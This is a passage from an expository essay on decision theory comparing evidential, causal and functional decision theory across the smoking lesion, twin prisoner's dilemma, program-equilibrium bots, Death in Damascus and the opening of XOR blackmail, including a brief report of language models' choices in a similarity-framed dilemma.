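Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion have the craving, and 10% of people without it. Suppose also that 87.5% of those with the craving smoke and 12.5% of those without it do, regardless of the lesion. These rates reproduce the 80% and 20% used above. If smoking is still worth $1,000 to her either way, an EDT agent who has checked for a craving calculates:

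| | Refrain | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| She has the craving | $108,000 | $109,000 |
| She does not | $892,000 | $893,000 |

Discovering the craving is terrible news, but she gets it before she acts, and refraining would not undo it. EDT now agrees with CDT in both rows.

Eells thought that a rational agent would always have some evidence that served the same purpose as the craving. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the defence's first premise, which is that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that she knows this. A lesion could then influence her choice only through beliefs and desires that made smoking look best. Knowing what those beliefs and desires were would remove the correlation without any physical sensation. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calls this knowledge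 a "metatickle". According to *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), Eells thought such an agent would work out the values of her options, lean towards one, and then recalculate in the light of that leaning.

Lewis objected that some agents don't know their own minds this well, and that a theory of rational choice should advise them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich objected that even an agent who knows her beliefs and desires may not know how they produce her choice. Her act could then still be evidence of something she hasn't taken into account.

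### Ratification, and the price in Newcomb's problem

Richard Jeffrey, who had given EDT its standard form, tried to reach the same advice by a different route. He proposed that agents should make only ratifiable decisions. A decision is ratifiable if the act still looks best by the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise: an act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B, where U(B | A) is the expected utility of B calculated with the probabilities of the states given A. In the lesion problem these values are:

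| | After deciding to refrain | After deciding to smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Value of refraining | $794,000 | $206,000 |
| Value of smoking | $795,000 | $207,000 |

Smoking is ratifiable but refraining is not, because an agent who has decided to refrain thinks that she is probably healthy and might as well smoke.

In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, because taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whichever decision the agent has reached. The tickle defence also supports two-boxing if the predictor relied on beliefs and desires that the agent knows about. An EDT agent who gives up one-boxing for either reason loses most of her expected winnings, and can no longer argue against two-boxers that one-boxers end up richer. This didn't trouble Eells or Jeffrey, who wanted EDT to agree with CDT, but it is a serious problem for anyone who adopted EDT because it takes one box.

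It is also doubtful that the resulting theory is still evidential. James Joyce argues that the case for choosing ratifiable acts already appeals to causal relations. Skyrms's definition supports him, because an agent who applies it must identify states that her act can't influence.

Deliberation does not always bring the two theories together, either. Huttegger describes an earlier argument by Skyrms that an EDT agent can fail to reach a decision in Newcomb's problem. The argument assumes that the correlation between her act and the prediction fades as she becomes surer of what she will do. While she is undecided, the correlation is strong and she leans towards one box. As she grows surer, the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and given two-boxing shrinks. When the gap reaches 0.001, the acts look equally good to her. If she leans any further towards one box, two-boxing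 looks better and she leans back. Huttegger solves this by letting the correlation fade as she learns about her own inclinations, even if she is still undecided. She then ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

Huttegger grants that EDT and CDT may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does. This exception gives an evidentialist a way to smoke and still take one box, because she can detect the lesion's influence by introspection but not everything the predictor has noticed about her. Whether an EDT agent takes one box then depends on how much of the predictor's evidence she shares, which the usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify.

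### How the lesion leads to smoking

The smoking lesion problem doesn't specify how the lesion causes smoking. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, a forum discussion, includes a complaint that people disagree about whether the agent can check if she enjoys smoking. Where the arrow from the lesion points in the causal graph depends on the answer.

The lesion might bypass deliberation, as in Bas van Fraassen's version, where the faulty gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's real choice is then whether to try to smoke. The graph needs separate nodes for her decision and her act, with an arrow from the lesion only to the act. Trying to smoke is not evidence of the lesion, so all three theories recommend trying.

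The lesion might instead affect how the agent reasons. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) draws separate nodes for the agent's decision theory and her picture of the world, and allows an arrow from the lesion to either. Sjölander points out that if everyone follows EDT or CDT, these two nodes completely determine the act, so the lesion can influence it only through them. But the correlation between the lesion and smoking may disappear when agents know which theory they follow. Suppose the lesion turned people into CDT agents, while everyone else followed EDT. The CDT agents would smoke. An EDT agent who knew which theory she followed would know she didn't have the lesion, so she would smoke too, and the correlation would disappear. A participant in the forum discussion considers the question ill defined when the lesion affects reasoning, because the agent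 may be unable to carry out some of the strategies under consideration.

If the lesion works through desires, as most versions suggest, the causal arrows run from the lesion to a desire and from the desire to the algorithm's output. All three theories recommend smoking to an agent who knows what she desires, so the dispute over this version concerns only agents who don't. Eells objected that such ignorance is contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that the problem is unfair to EDT. In a population of EDT agents with the payoffs above, nobody would smoke, so an EDT agent who believed in the correlation would be wrong about the people around her. Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to replace the problem with others in which EDT fails even for agents with self-knowledge.

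The blog post on Ahmed's book gives a version that avoids the complaint about the population. The gene causes such an overwhelming desire to smoke that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so they smoke even if they follow EDT. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent doesn't have the gene and would slightly enjoy smoking, but she doesn't know how strong her desire is. Refraining would show her that she is healthy, so she should refrain according to EDT and smoke according to CDT. The post's author is not fully convinced that the story is coherent, but sees no reason why a rational person must know all her desires, and notes that many popular psychological theories explain what people do by desires they don't know they have.

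## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without learning what the other has chosen. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with this structure in 1950 for the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker added the prison sentences and the name. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars instead, and make the other player the agent's psychological twin:

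| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

The twins know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. They choose in separate rooms, and neither choice affects the other. A CDT agent defects because defecting gains her $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because cooperating is evidence that her twin will too. An FDT agent treats both choices as outputs of one function. If the function returns "defect", both defect, and if it returns "cooperate", both cooperate and get $1,000,000. She therefore cooperates.

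The argument for cooperating is older than FDT. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who each know the other is rational should be able to cooperate. A later writer compared the players to two good students who get the same answer to the same arithmetic problem. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality".

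### Two Newcomb problems side by side

The table uses the same amounts as Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. In his version, each prisoner may take a transparent box holding $1,000, and if she leaves it, her partner receives $1 million. She can therefore take $1,000 for certain, and she may also receive $1 million, but her own choice cannot affect whether she does. The only apparent difference is that her million depends on her partner leaving his $1,000, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on a prediction that she will leave hers.

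Lewis argued that this difference is inessential. The prediction need not come before the choice, provided the choice has no influence on it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could justify one. Watching a replica of the agent is one such process, and her partner can serve as the replica, though perhaps a poor one.

He does not have to be a good one. Let A be the probability that he chooses as she does if she defects, and B the probability that he does so if she cooperates. Conditioning on each act gives:

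Cooperate: B × $1,000,000

Defect: $1,000 + (1 − A) × $1,000,000

Cooperating is worth more than defecting when A + B exceeds 1.001, so the average of A and B has to exceed 50.05%, as with Newcomb's predictor. Only the average matters, so if 90% of defectors have partners who defect and only 20% of cooperators have partners who cooperate, cooperating is still worth more by this measure, at $200,000 compared with $101,000 for defecting. Lewis writes the threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the thousand to the million. The threshold is higher in games where defecting gains relatively more. If mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing, r is 1/2 and the threshold is 75%.

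Lewis would defect no matter how alike the two prisoners were, for the same reason that he would take both boxes. Some people refuse to trust their intuitions about anything as far-fetched as Newcomb's problem, and Lewis replied that it is equivalent to the prisoner's dilemma, which is common in real life. But not everyone accepts that players in ordinary dilemmas have reason to think their choices are correlated. Lewis conceded that if two prisoners are too unlike each other, or both likely to choose at random, the theories no longer conflict and everyone should defect.

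Soares gives an everyday example where the similarity between the players is easier to believe. Someone who has made a New Year's resolution to diet would like to break it today and have her future selves keep it. Those future selves are her twins, and if she isn't willing to give up a little comfort today, they probably won't be either. Unlike the case with separate rooms, this one may also involve causation, because breaking a diet today may cause her to break it tomorrow, and a CDT agent can take that into account.

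### Common knowledge of rationality

The one-shot dilemma was Soares's main evidence that the dispute is about more than how to formalise problems. He traced his disagreement with game theorists about it to their assumption of common knowledge of rationality: every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that the others know it, and so on. In the exchange MIRI published, he argued that "rational" here amounts to "follows CDT". If it meant "follows FDT", the same assumption would lead to cooperation.

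His argument depends on what counts as a best response. A player's best response is the act that does best given her beliefs about the other players. As in Newcomb's problem, which act does best depends on what she holds fixed when she imagines choosing differently. If an agent is certain that her twin will cooperate, her best response is to defect and collect $1,001,000 if she holds the twin's act fixed, but to cooperate if she holds fixed the link between their choices.

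A game theorist can answer that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't need common knowledge of anything, because defecting is better under any belief about the other player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* give a short proof. Let q(s) be the probability that the other player does s. The expected utility of an act m is then:

U(m, q) = Σ q(s) U(m, s)

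If m has higher utility than some other act for every s, it also has higher expected utility for every q. The proof is sound, but it uses the same q for both acts. Someone who conditions on her act, or who intervenes on a function that her twin also computes, uses a different q for cooperating than for defecting. So the answer removes the assumption about what the players know of each other, but still assumes that q is the same for both acts, which Soares disputes.

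Another possible answer is that game theory does not include its own theory of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who denies that decisions involving several agents call for a special concept of rationality. Game theorists could then use whichever decision theory turned out to be right. This fits the commenter's complaint that CDT is not meant to capture mainstream game theory, but it still requires a choice between decision theories, which the commenter had hoped to avoid.

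The game theorist might instead object to the payoff table, as some one-boxers do when the predictor is completely reliable. If the twins cannot choose differently from each other, two of the four outcomes are impossible, and Soares has used ordinary methods to solve a different game. But Lewis would defect even if he were certain that the twins would choose alike, so removing those two outcomes settles the question only for someone who already agrees that a decision should ignore them.

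The game theorist Ken Binmore raised a different worry in the 1980s. He wrote that a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who do not reason as she does, and to exploit their mistakes. FDT allows for this, since an FDT agent defects if she knows that her opponent will cooperate regardless. But her cooperation therefore depends on detailed knowledge of the other player. It isn't quite enough that both follow FDT, because the variable she intervenes on is the procedure's output for her particular beliefs, graph and observations. Two FDT agents with different beliefs run the same procedure on different inputs, and someone must specify how their outputs are related.

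### Copies that are not exact

The anonymous commenter thought that a theory of similarity between algorithms would depend on their details, and proposed a model. Two algorithms share certain parameters, and each draws its act at random from a distribution that those parameters determine. In the simplest version, the two share only a probability θ of cooperating. Each agent gets $1,000,000 if the other cooperates and a further $1,000 if it defects itself, so its expected payoff is:

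θ × $1,000,000 + (1 − θ) × $1,000 = $1,000 + θ × $999,000

An FDT agent that regards θ, the probability that each copy cooperates, as the output of its algorithm sets θ to 1 and cooperates. An EDT agent's choice depends on what it knows about θ. If it knows that θ is 0.5, its own action is no evidence about the other copy's, so it prefers to defect. If it considers every value of θ equally likely, the probability that the other copy cooperates is 2/3 given its own cooperation and 1/3 given its own defection, so it prefers to cooperate. A CDT agent prefers to defect in both cases.

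In the commenter's fuller version, the parameters also depend on private information that each agent has picked up since the algorithms split, so each has to estimate what the other may have learned. An FDT agent's output on its own information fixes the other agent's act only if both have the same information. Suppose this has probability s, and that the other agent's act is independent of that output when their information differs. Cooperating then costs the agent $1,000 and gains it an expected s × $1,000,000, so it cooperates whenever s is above 0.1%. This threshold is equivalent to Lewis's 50.05%, because a partner who copies the agent 0.1% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin makes the same choice as the agent 50.05% of the time.

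The commenter asked whether there was any kind of functional similarity that this model could not represent. Soares thought the model was general enough, provided that the distribution could come from any computer program. But a pair of programs and a distribution do not determine which variable the agent sets. The agent cooperates if it sets θ and defects if it sets only its own draw.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for players who are partially similar. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In a similarity equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy if each of the others made the same change with probability b. Setting b to 0 gives the Nash equilibrium, and b = 1 is the case of exact copies. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, mutual cooperation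 is the only similarity equilibrium once b exceeds 0.5. Some games have no similarity equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1. The definition leaves open whether a rational agent should count on others to make the same change, and Kundu and colleagues note that a causal decision theorist would still defect at any b.

They also gave nine language models a dilemma with those payoffs, telling each that the other agent reasoned about such strategic problems in a way X% similar to its own. X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, with ten samples for each decision. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating, which they first did at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and in one response at 100% it argued that both players would defect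 because they reasoned the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell to zero. GPT-4o mixed the two acts throughout. The scores did not measure anything, and the models often overlooked where a score was said to come from. When the prompt attributed it to random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, of the five models tested, recognised it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated at 100%. The cooperation is therefore weak evidence that the models had worked out how their choices depended on each other.

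### When each agent models the other

Soares pointed out that, in the commenter's model, the reasoning may never end if agent A bases its beliefs on a model of agent B and B bases its beliefs on a model of A. His example was matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other from their source code. If the first is going to show heads, the second foresees this and shows tails, but the first foresees that too and switches to tails. No pair of choices is consistent with both predictions. If each program tried to predict the other by running it, neither would finish.

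*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the loop with an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program could. The oracle takes a number p and a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, and answers whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

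The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 more than half the time, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answered yes more often than no, the program would return 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer no every time. If it answered no more often than yes, it would have to answer yes every time. The oracle must therefore answer yes and no equally often, and the program then returns 1 exactly half the time.

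Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that answers all such questions consistently. An agent can use it to choose between two acts by asking a question whose answer is yes if the first act has the higher expected utility and no if the second does. In matching pennies, each player then shows heads half the time, which is the standard game-theoretic solution. More generally, these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to it. Soares thinks this may justify the axiom of common knowledge of rationality, because the result assumes only that agents have probabilistic information about each other's code.

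However, these agents use CDT. Each evaluates an act by substituting it for its own output while leaving the other agent's program unchanged, even if the two programs are identical. In the twin dilemma, each would correctly expect the other to defect, and both would defect. Soares explained that the construction uses CDT partly because FDT still lacks a general procedure for computing logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if a computation returned a different output. Reflective oracles thus give the agents the correct expectations that the commenter demanded, but the agents still need a rule for determining which outputs vary together.

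All the agents must also consult the same oracle, an assumption that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes as hard to justify. The paper does bring reflective oracles somewhat closer to real machines. Some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer until it settles on the right one, though it may never be able to tell that it has settled.

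### Programs that read each other's code

Players can also predict each other if they submit programs that read each other's source code before choosing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) credits Moshe Tennenholtz with the idea of a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses a program to submit. In a simple cooperative example, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, but both defect if one contains an extra comment.

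Barasz and colleagues study a less brittle program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on finding a proof about the other. They do so because of Löb's theorem, by which, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA also proves P.

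Let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", B for "the second cooperates with the first", and □P for "PA proves P". The argument has four steps:

1. □B → A and □A → B, because each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof that both cooperate yields a proof for each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from the first two steps.
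4. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

PA can prove each of the first three lines, so the theorem applies and both searches succeed. Neither program has to run the other, so they don't loop forever. They can even be written in different programming languages. Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but a bounded version of the theorem gives the same result for programs that stop at a sufficiently large proof length.

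Cooperation between FairBots does not require anyone to give up CDT. If a CDT agent knows that her opponent has submitted FairBot, she should submit FairBot too, because this causes the opponent's program to find a proof and cooperate. She then gets $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 she would get by submitting a program that always defects. In this case, the commenter was right that ordinary tools are enough once the problem specifies precisely how the players predict each other. But that specification adds a causal path from one player's submission to the other's act, which the twins in their separate rooms lack.

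If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so passes up $1,000. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof may use the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues looked for a useful sense in which one such program is best, but ran into several obstacles.

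FairBot and PrudentBot search only for reasons to cooperate. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and they would cooperate with anyone. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum author, describes a program that searches both for a proof that it should cooperate and for a proof that it should defect. It goes through the proofs in order and acts on the first of either kind that it finds. If it finds neither, it runs forever. Roughly, it should cooperate if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defect if a proof of the opponent's defection comes earlier in the order than a proof of its own defection. If PA were inconsistent, the result would depend on the order of the search. The program cooperates with itself and defects against an unconditional defector, but like FairBot it does not exploit an unconditional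 cooperator. The author found the two conditions by brute force and has no rationale for them.

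## Death in Damascus, where the predictor cannot be escaped

Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus is a decision problem with the structure of matching pennies, in which one player, Death, can foresee the other's every move and so would always win. They based it on an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces the story back through a 1933 play by Somerset Maugham to the ninth century or earlier.

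Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book that someone drew up weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if he is in the city written in the book, and survives otherwise. In their version the two cities are equally attractive. Yudkowsky and Soares make Death's predictions perfect, value survival at $1,000,000 and charge $1,000 for the journey:

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
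|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent flees to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

EDT and FDT agents both stay, because they will die in either city and fleeing costs $1,000. Conditional on either act, Death is certain to be in the same city as the agent, so an EDT agent values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1,000. An FDT agent gets the same figures by supposing different outputs of her algorithm, because the entry in the book changes with the output.

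### Why CDT gives no stable answer

A CDT agent knows that her choice has no influence on the book. If q is the probability that Death goes to Aleppo, she uses the same q for both acts:

Stay: q × $1,000,000

Flee: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

In Newcomb's problem, the probability of a full box cancels out of this comparison. In Death in Damascus, the better act depends on q, and q depends on what she expects to do. Suppose she is 90% confident that she will stay. Then q is 0.1, so staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000. Once she notices that she prefers to flee, she has reason to expect that she will. If she becomes 90% confident of fleeing, q rises to 0.9, so staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing only $99,000. Now she prefers to stay, and the reasoning starts again. She faces decision instability, because expecting to choose either act makes the other look better.

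Death does not have to be a perfect predictor for this to happen. Suppose he is right with probability r whichever city she chooses. If she is certain that she will stay, fleeing looks better to her when

r × $1,000,000 − $1,000 > (1 − r) × $1,000,000

This simplifies to r > 0.5005, which is also the accuracy at which EDT and CDT part ways in Newcomb's problem.

In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares granted that a machine following CDT's equation exactly would either crash or loop forever. Yudkowsky and Soares describe four ways for the agent to get out of the loop. She could ride to Aleppo while still believing that she will stay in Damascus. She could keep revising her beliefs until Death arrives, or she could stop after some number of rounds and do whatever looks best then. Or she could find beliefs that give her no reason to change them.

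### The equilibrium version of CDT

The last of these is the proposal of James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, who both build on Skyrms's model of deliberation. The agent gradually raises her probability of doing whatever currently looks better, without jumping to certainty, and recalculates as she goes. She stops when the two acts look equally good:

q × $1,000,000 = (1 − q) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The solution is q = 0.4995. She therefore gives fleeing a probability of 0.4995 and staying a probability of 0.5005, and values each act at $499,500. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $500,500, but their own payoffs give the lower figure.)

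Joyce thinks an agent should continue deliberating to this point because she should use all the relevant evidence freely available to her, and her own preferences are evidence about where Death is. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. If she firmly decided to go to either city, she could foresee wishing that she had chosen the other.

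They disagree about what she should do once she is indifferent. Joyce allows her to go to either city. Armendt reads Arntzenius as recommending a mixed act, in which she goes to each city with the probability she has assigned to it. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that such proposals often depend on a mistaken calculation of expected utility, and tentatively sides with Joyce.

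On either view she may pay $1,000 to travel to Aleppo and die there. In the 2017 version of their paper, Levinstein and Soares argue that she will do so about half the time, because a rational agent's confidence that she will do something should match how often she does it. If so, she pays an average of $499.50 in fares, while an FDT agent pays nothing and is no more likely to die.

Each act is worth about half a million dollars to her because she evaluates it as if she had an even chance of surviving:

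P(survive | stay) = 0, but P(survive | do(stay)) = 0.4995

P(survive | flee) = 0, but P(survive | do(flee)) = 0.5005

She believes the conditional probabilities, which are zero, but chooses by the others.

### Bets on survival

That mismatch can cost her more than the fare. *Death in Damascus*, an online article about the case, reports an example that Yudkowsky raised with Joyce. When the agent chooses a city, she can also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. She puts her chance of survival at about one half, so she values the ticket at about $5.50 and buys it, but she never survives and always loses the dollar.

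Arif Ahmed's example works the other way round, with an offer that she should apparently accept but turns down. For $1 she can buy a coin that is truly random, so that Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land. If she lets the coin choose her city, she has a real 50% chance of survival. She also pays the fare half the time, so buying the coin is worth:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499

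By CDT's calculation, however, the better of staying and fleeing is worth at least $499,500 whatever the value of q, so she refuses the coin to save its $1 cost, and she dies.

The blog post *Dicing with death* replies that Ahmed's argument neglects the dynamics of deliberation. An agent who refused the coin and resolved to stay would expect Death in Damascus, so CDT would no longer endorse staying. The point is correct, but it gives her no reason to buy the coin. According to the post, the only equilibrium is for her to be exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin.

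A causal theorist can also say that the coin only sends the agent to a city where she could have gone for free. Lewis made a similar point about Newcomb's problem when he said that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. But a two-boxer can add that she took all the money available, and the agent who refuses the coin can't claim anything like that. Wherever she goes, she would have survived in the other city by CDT's own way of imagining alternatives, and she knew this before she set out. This makes the coin a harder case for CDT than Newcomb's problem.

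Equilibrium may not be available. Schwarz imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. An agent who firmly chooses a city has a 40% chance of survival, while one who deliberates until she is indifferent has none. Choosing firmly is clearly better, but neither city is ratifiable, because once the agent has settled on one, the other offers a 60% chance of survival.

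### Olympus, the button and the lesion

Levinstein and Soares designed a variant, Death on Olympus, that doesn't depend on how CDT deals with instability. The agent values escaping Death at $1,000. She can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
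|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing Olympus is worse than going to either city. A CDT agent therefore rules it out, dies in one of the cities and gets nothing. EDT and FDT agents climb, meet Death at the top and get $500. The only version of CDT that Levinstein and Soares know of that might avoid this result is Wolfgang Spohn's, which also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. They treat climbing as much less controversial than one-boxing. But one-boxing is also a dominated act that leaves people richer, so a philosopher who rejects it because it is dominated has the same reason to reject climbing.

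In 2007, Andy Egan offered two further variants as counterexamples to CDT. In the first, an agent would like to press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she doesn't want to die. Under Joyce's procedure, she ends up very unlikely to press it. FDT's recommendation depends on what makes someone a psychopath. Levinstein and Soares assume that psychopathy consists in how a person would act in various circumstances, which the person's algorithm determines. On that assumption, an agent following FDT reasons that she would be a psychopath if she pressed the button, so she doesn't press it.

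In Murder Lesion, which Levinstein and Soares present with Joyce's figures, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. 20% of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10 and not shooting 0. If the agent thinks she has a 20% chance of having the lesion, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so a CDT agent is at first inclined to shoot. But two thirds of shooters have the lesion, so as she leans towards shooting, she becomes more confident that she has it. She is indifferent when that confidence reaches 25%, which happens when she gives shooting a probability of about 0.32. If the correlation were nearly perfect, she would shoot a quarter of the time and average −7.5, while people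 who never shot would get 0.

According to Levinstein and Soares, the case is underspecified for an FDT agent. The lesion cannot change what a fixed function returns for given inputs, so it must affect the act in some other way. In one of their specifications, a hard-wired routine takes over with probability y, and the lesion affects which routine the agent has. FDT's output then matters only when the routine does not take over, so choosing to shoot adds 2 − 2y to the agent's expected payoff, and FDT recommends shooting. They grant that people who shoot may do worse on average, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Two-boxers defend their choice in much the same way.

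### What counts as a best response

The anonymous commenter thought the flaw lay in Death in Damascus itself rather than in CDT. Game theorists usually assume that players have correct expectations, including about their own behaviour, and that each player acts optimally given those expectations. A CDT agent who is certain to meet Death cannot satisfy both assumptions by settling on a city, because whichever city she correctly expects to choose, her best response is to choose the other. The commenter concluded that either Death sometimes misses her, or she is wrong about what she will do, or she fails to act on her beliefs. On this view, no rational agent could face a problem that rules out rational agents in this way, so CDT's prescription for it would be irrelevant.

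Randomizing doesn't remove the difficulty, because Death can foresee the outcome. In ordinary matching pennies, when both players show heads half the time, their expectations are correct and neither has a better response, but only because neither can foresee how the other's coin will land. If Death knew only the agent's probabilities, the equilibrium calculation would be accurate and she would survive about half the time. A full statement of the problem therefore has to specify which random events Death can predict. The commenter noticed that the CDT calculation gives some weight to dodging Death, which is stipulated to be impossible, and suspected that this misrepresented CDT. Soares replied that CDT requires it. The agent knows that she can't escape, but under CDT's equation she evaluates each act as if Death's location were independent of it.

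His main answer was that the commenter had used CDT's notion of a best response. As in the twin dilemma, the best response depends on what the agent holds fixed. An FDT agent expects to stay in Damascus and meet Death there. When she imagines fleeing, she imagines meeting Death in Aleppo and losing $1,000. Staying is therefore her best response, her expectations are correct, and Death finds her as promised. The statement is consistent for her, though not for a CDT agent who settles on a city.

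CDT's problem doesn't depend on escape being impossible, because it persists when Death is slightly fallible. If he is right 99% of the time, an agent has a 1% chance of survival whether she stays or flees, so EDT and FDT agents value staying at $10,000 and fleeing at $9,000. Escaping Death involves no contradiction in this version, but a CDT agent still can't settle on a city, and her equilibrium probability of fleeing is still about 0.4995.

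Describing the case precisely therefore shows when the equilibrium calculation is accurate, and which combinations of foresight, self-knowledge and best response are impossible. The article on the case also points out that the description omits how Death decides whom to warn. If the warning depended on how the agent would respond to it, she might face a different problem. But none of these details settles whether Death's location should change when the agent imagines going elsewhere. Soares is right that the commenter's argument assumes one answer to that question, but this doesn't show that FDT's answer is correct.

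### Accepting the instability

Some causal theorists think that CDT needs no repair. Armendt argues that the theory evaluates acts by the agent's current beliefs, so its recommendation should change when those beliefs change. Changing a recommendation for no reason would be a flaw, but these changes reflect new information. Deliberation may end because the agent reaches equilibrium, gets tired or runs out of time. In each case, the rational act is the one that looks best by the beliefs she has when she stops, so it can differ from one deliberator to another.

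On this view, Egan's intuition that it is irrational to shoot in Murder Lesion comes from stopping the deliberation after one step. After one more step, the agent would take her reluctance to shoot as evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, and shooting would look better again. Armendt also doubts that people could calculate the equilibrium in complicated cases, and offers a shortcut. Someone who sees that her deliberation is heading for a tie can just pick an act. She may foresee that she will regret her choice, but Armendt doesn't count this against it, because she would regret either act.

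This defence is coherent, and in Gibbard and Harper's original version an agent loses nothing by picking, because the cities are equally attractive. When the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000, an agent who just picks may still pay it, even though she knows that Death will be waiting in whichever city she chooses. CDT counts the fare against going to Aleppo, but at equilibrium she also calculates that she is 0.1 percentage points more likely to survive there. That is worth exactly $1,000 to her, so she is indifferent between the cities.

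## XOR blackmail, where a letter's arrival depends on the reply

Death in Damascus makes trouble for CDT. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, devised a problem that makes trouble for EDT, in which an agent's reply to a letter helps to determine whether she receives it. Levinstein and Soares tell it under its usual name, XOR blackmail. (XOR is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.)

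A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, known to be accurate and honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking her for $1,000. He predicts how she would respond to it, and sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:
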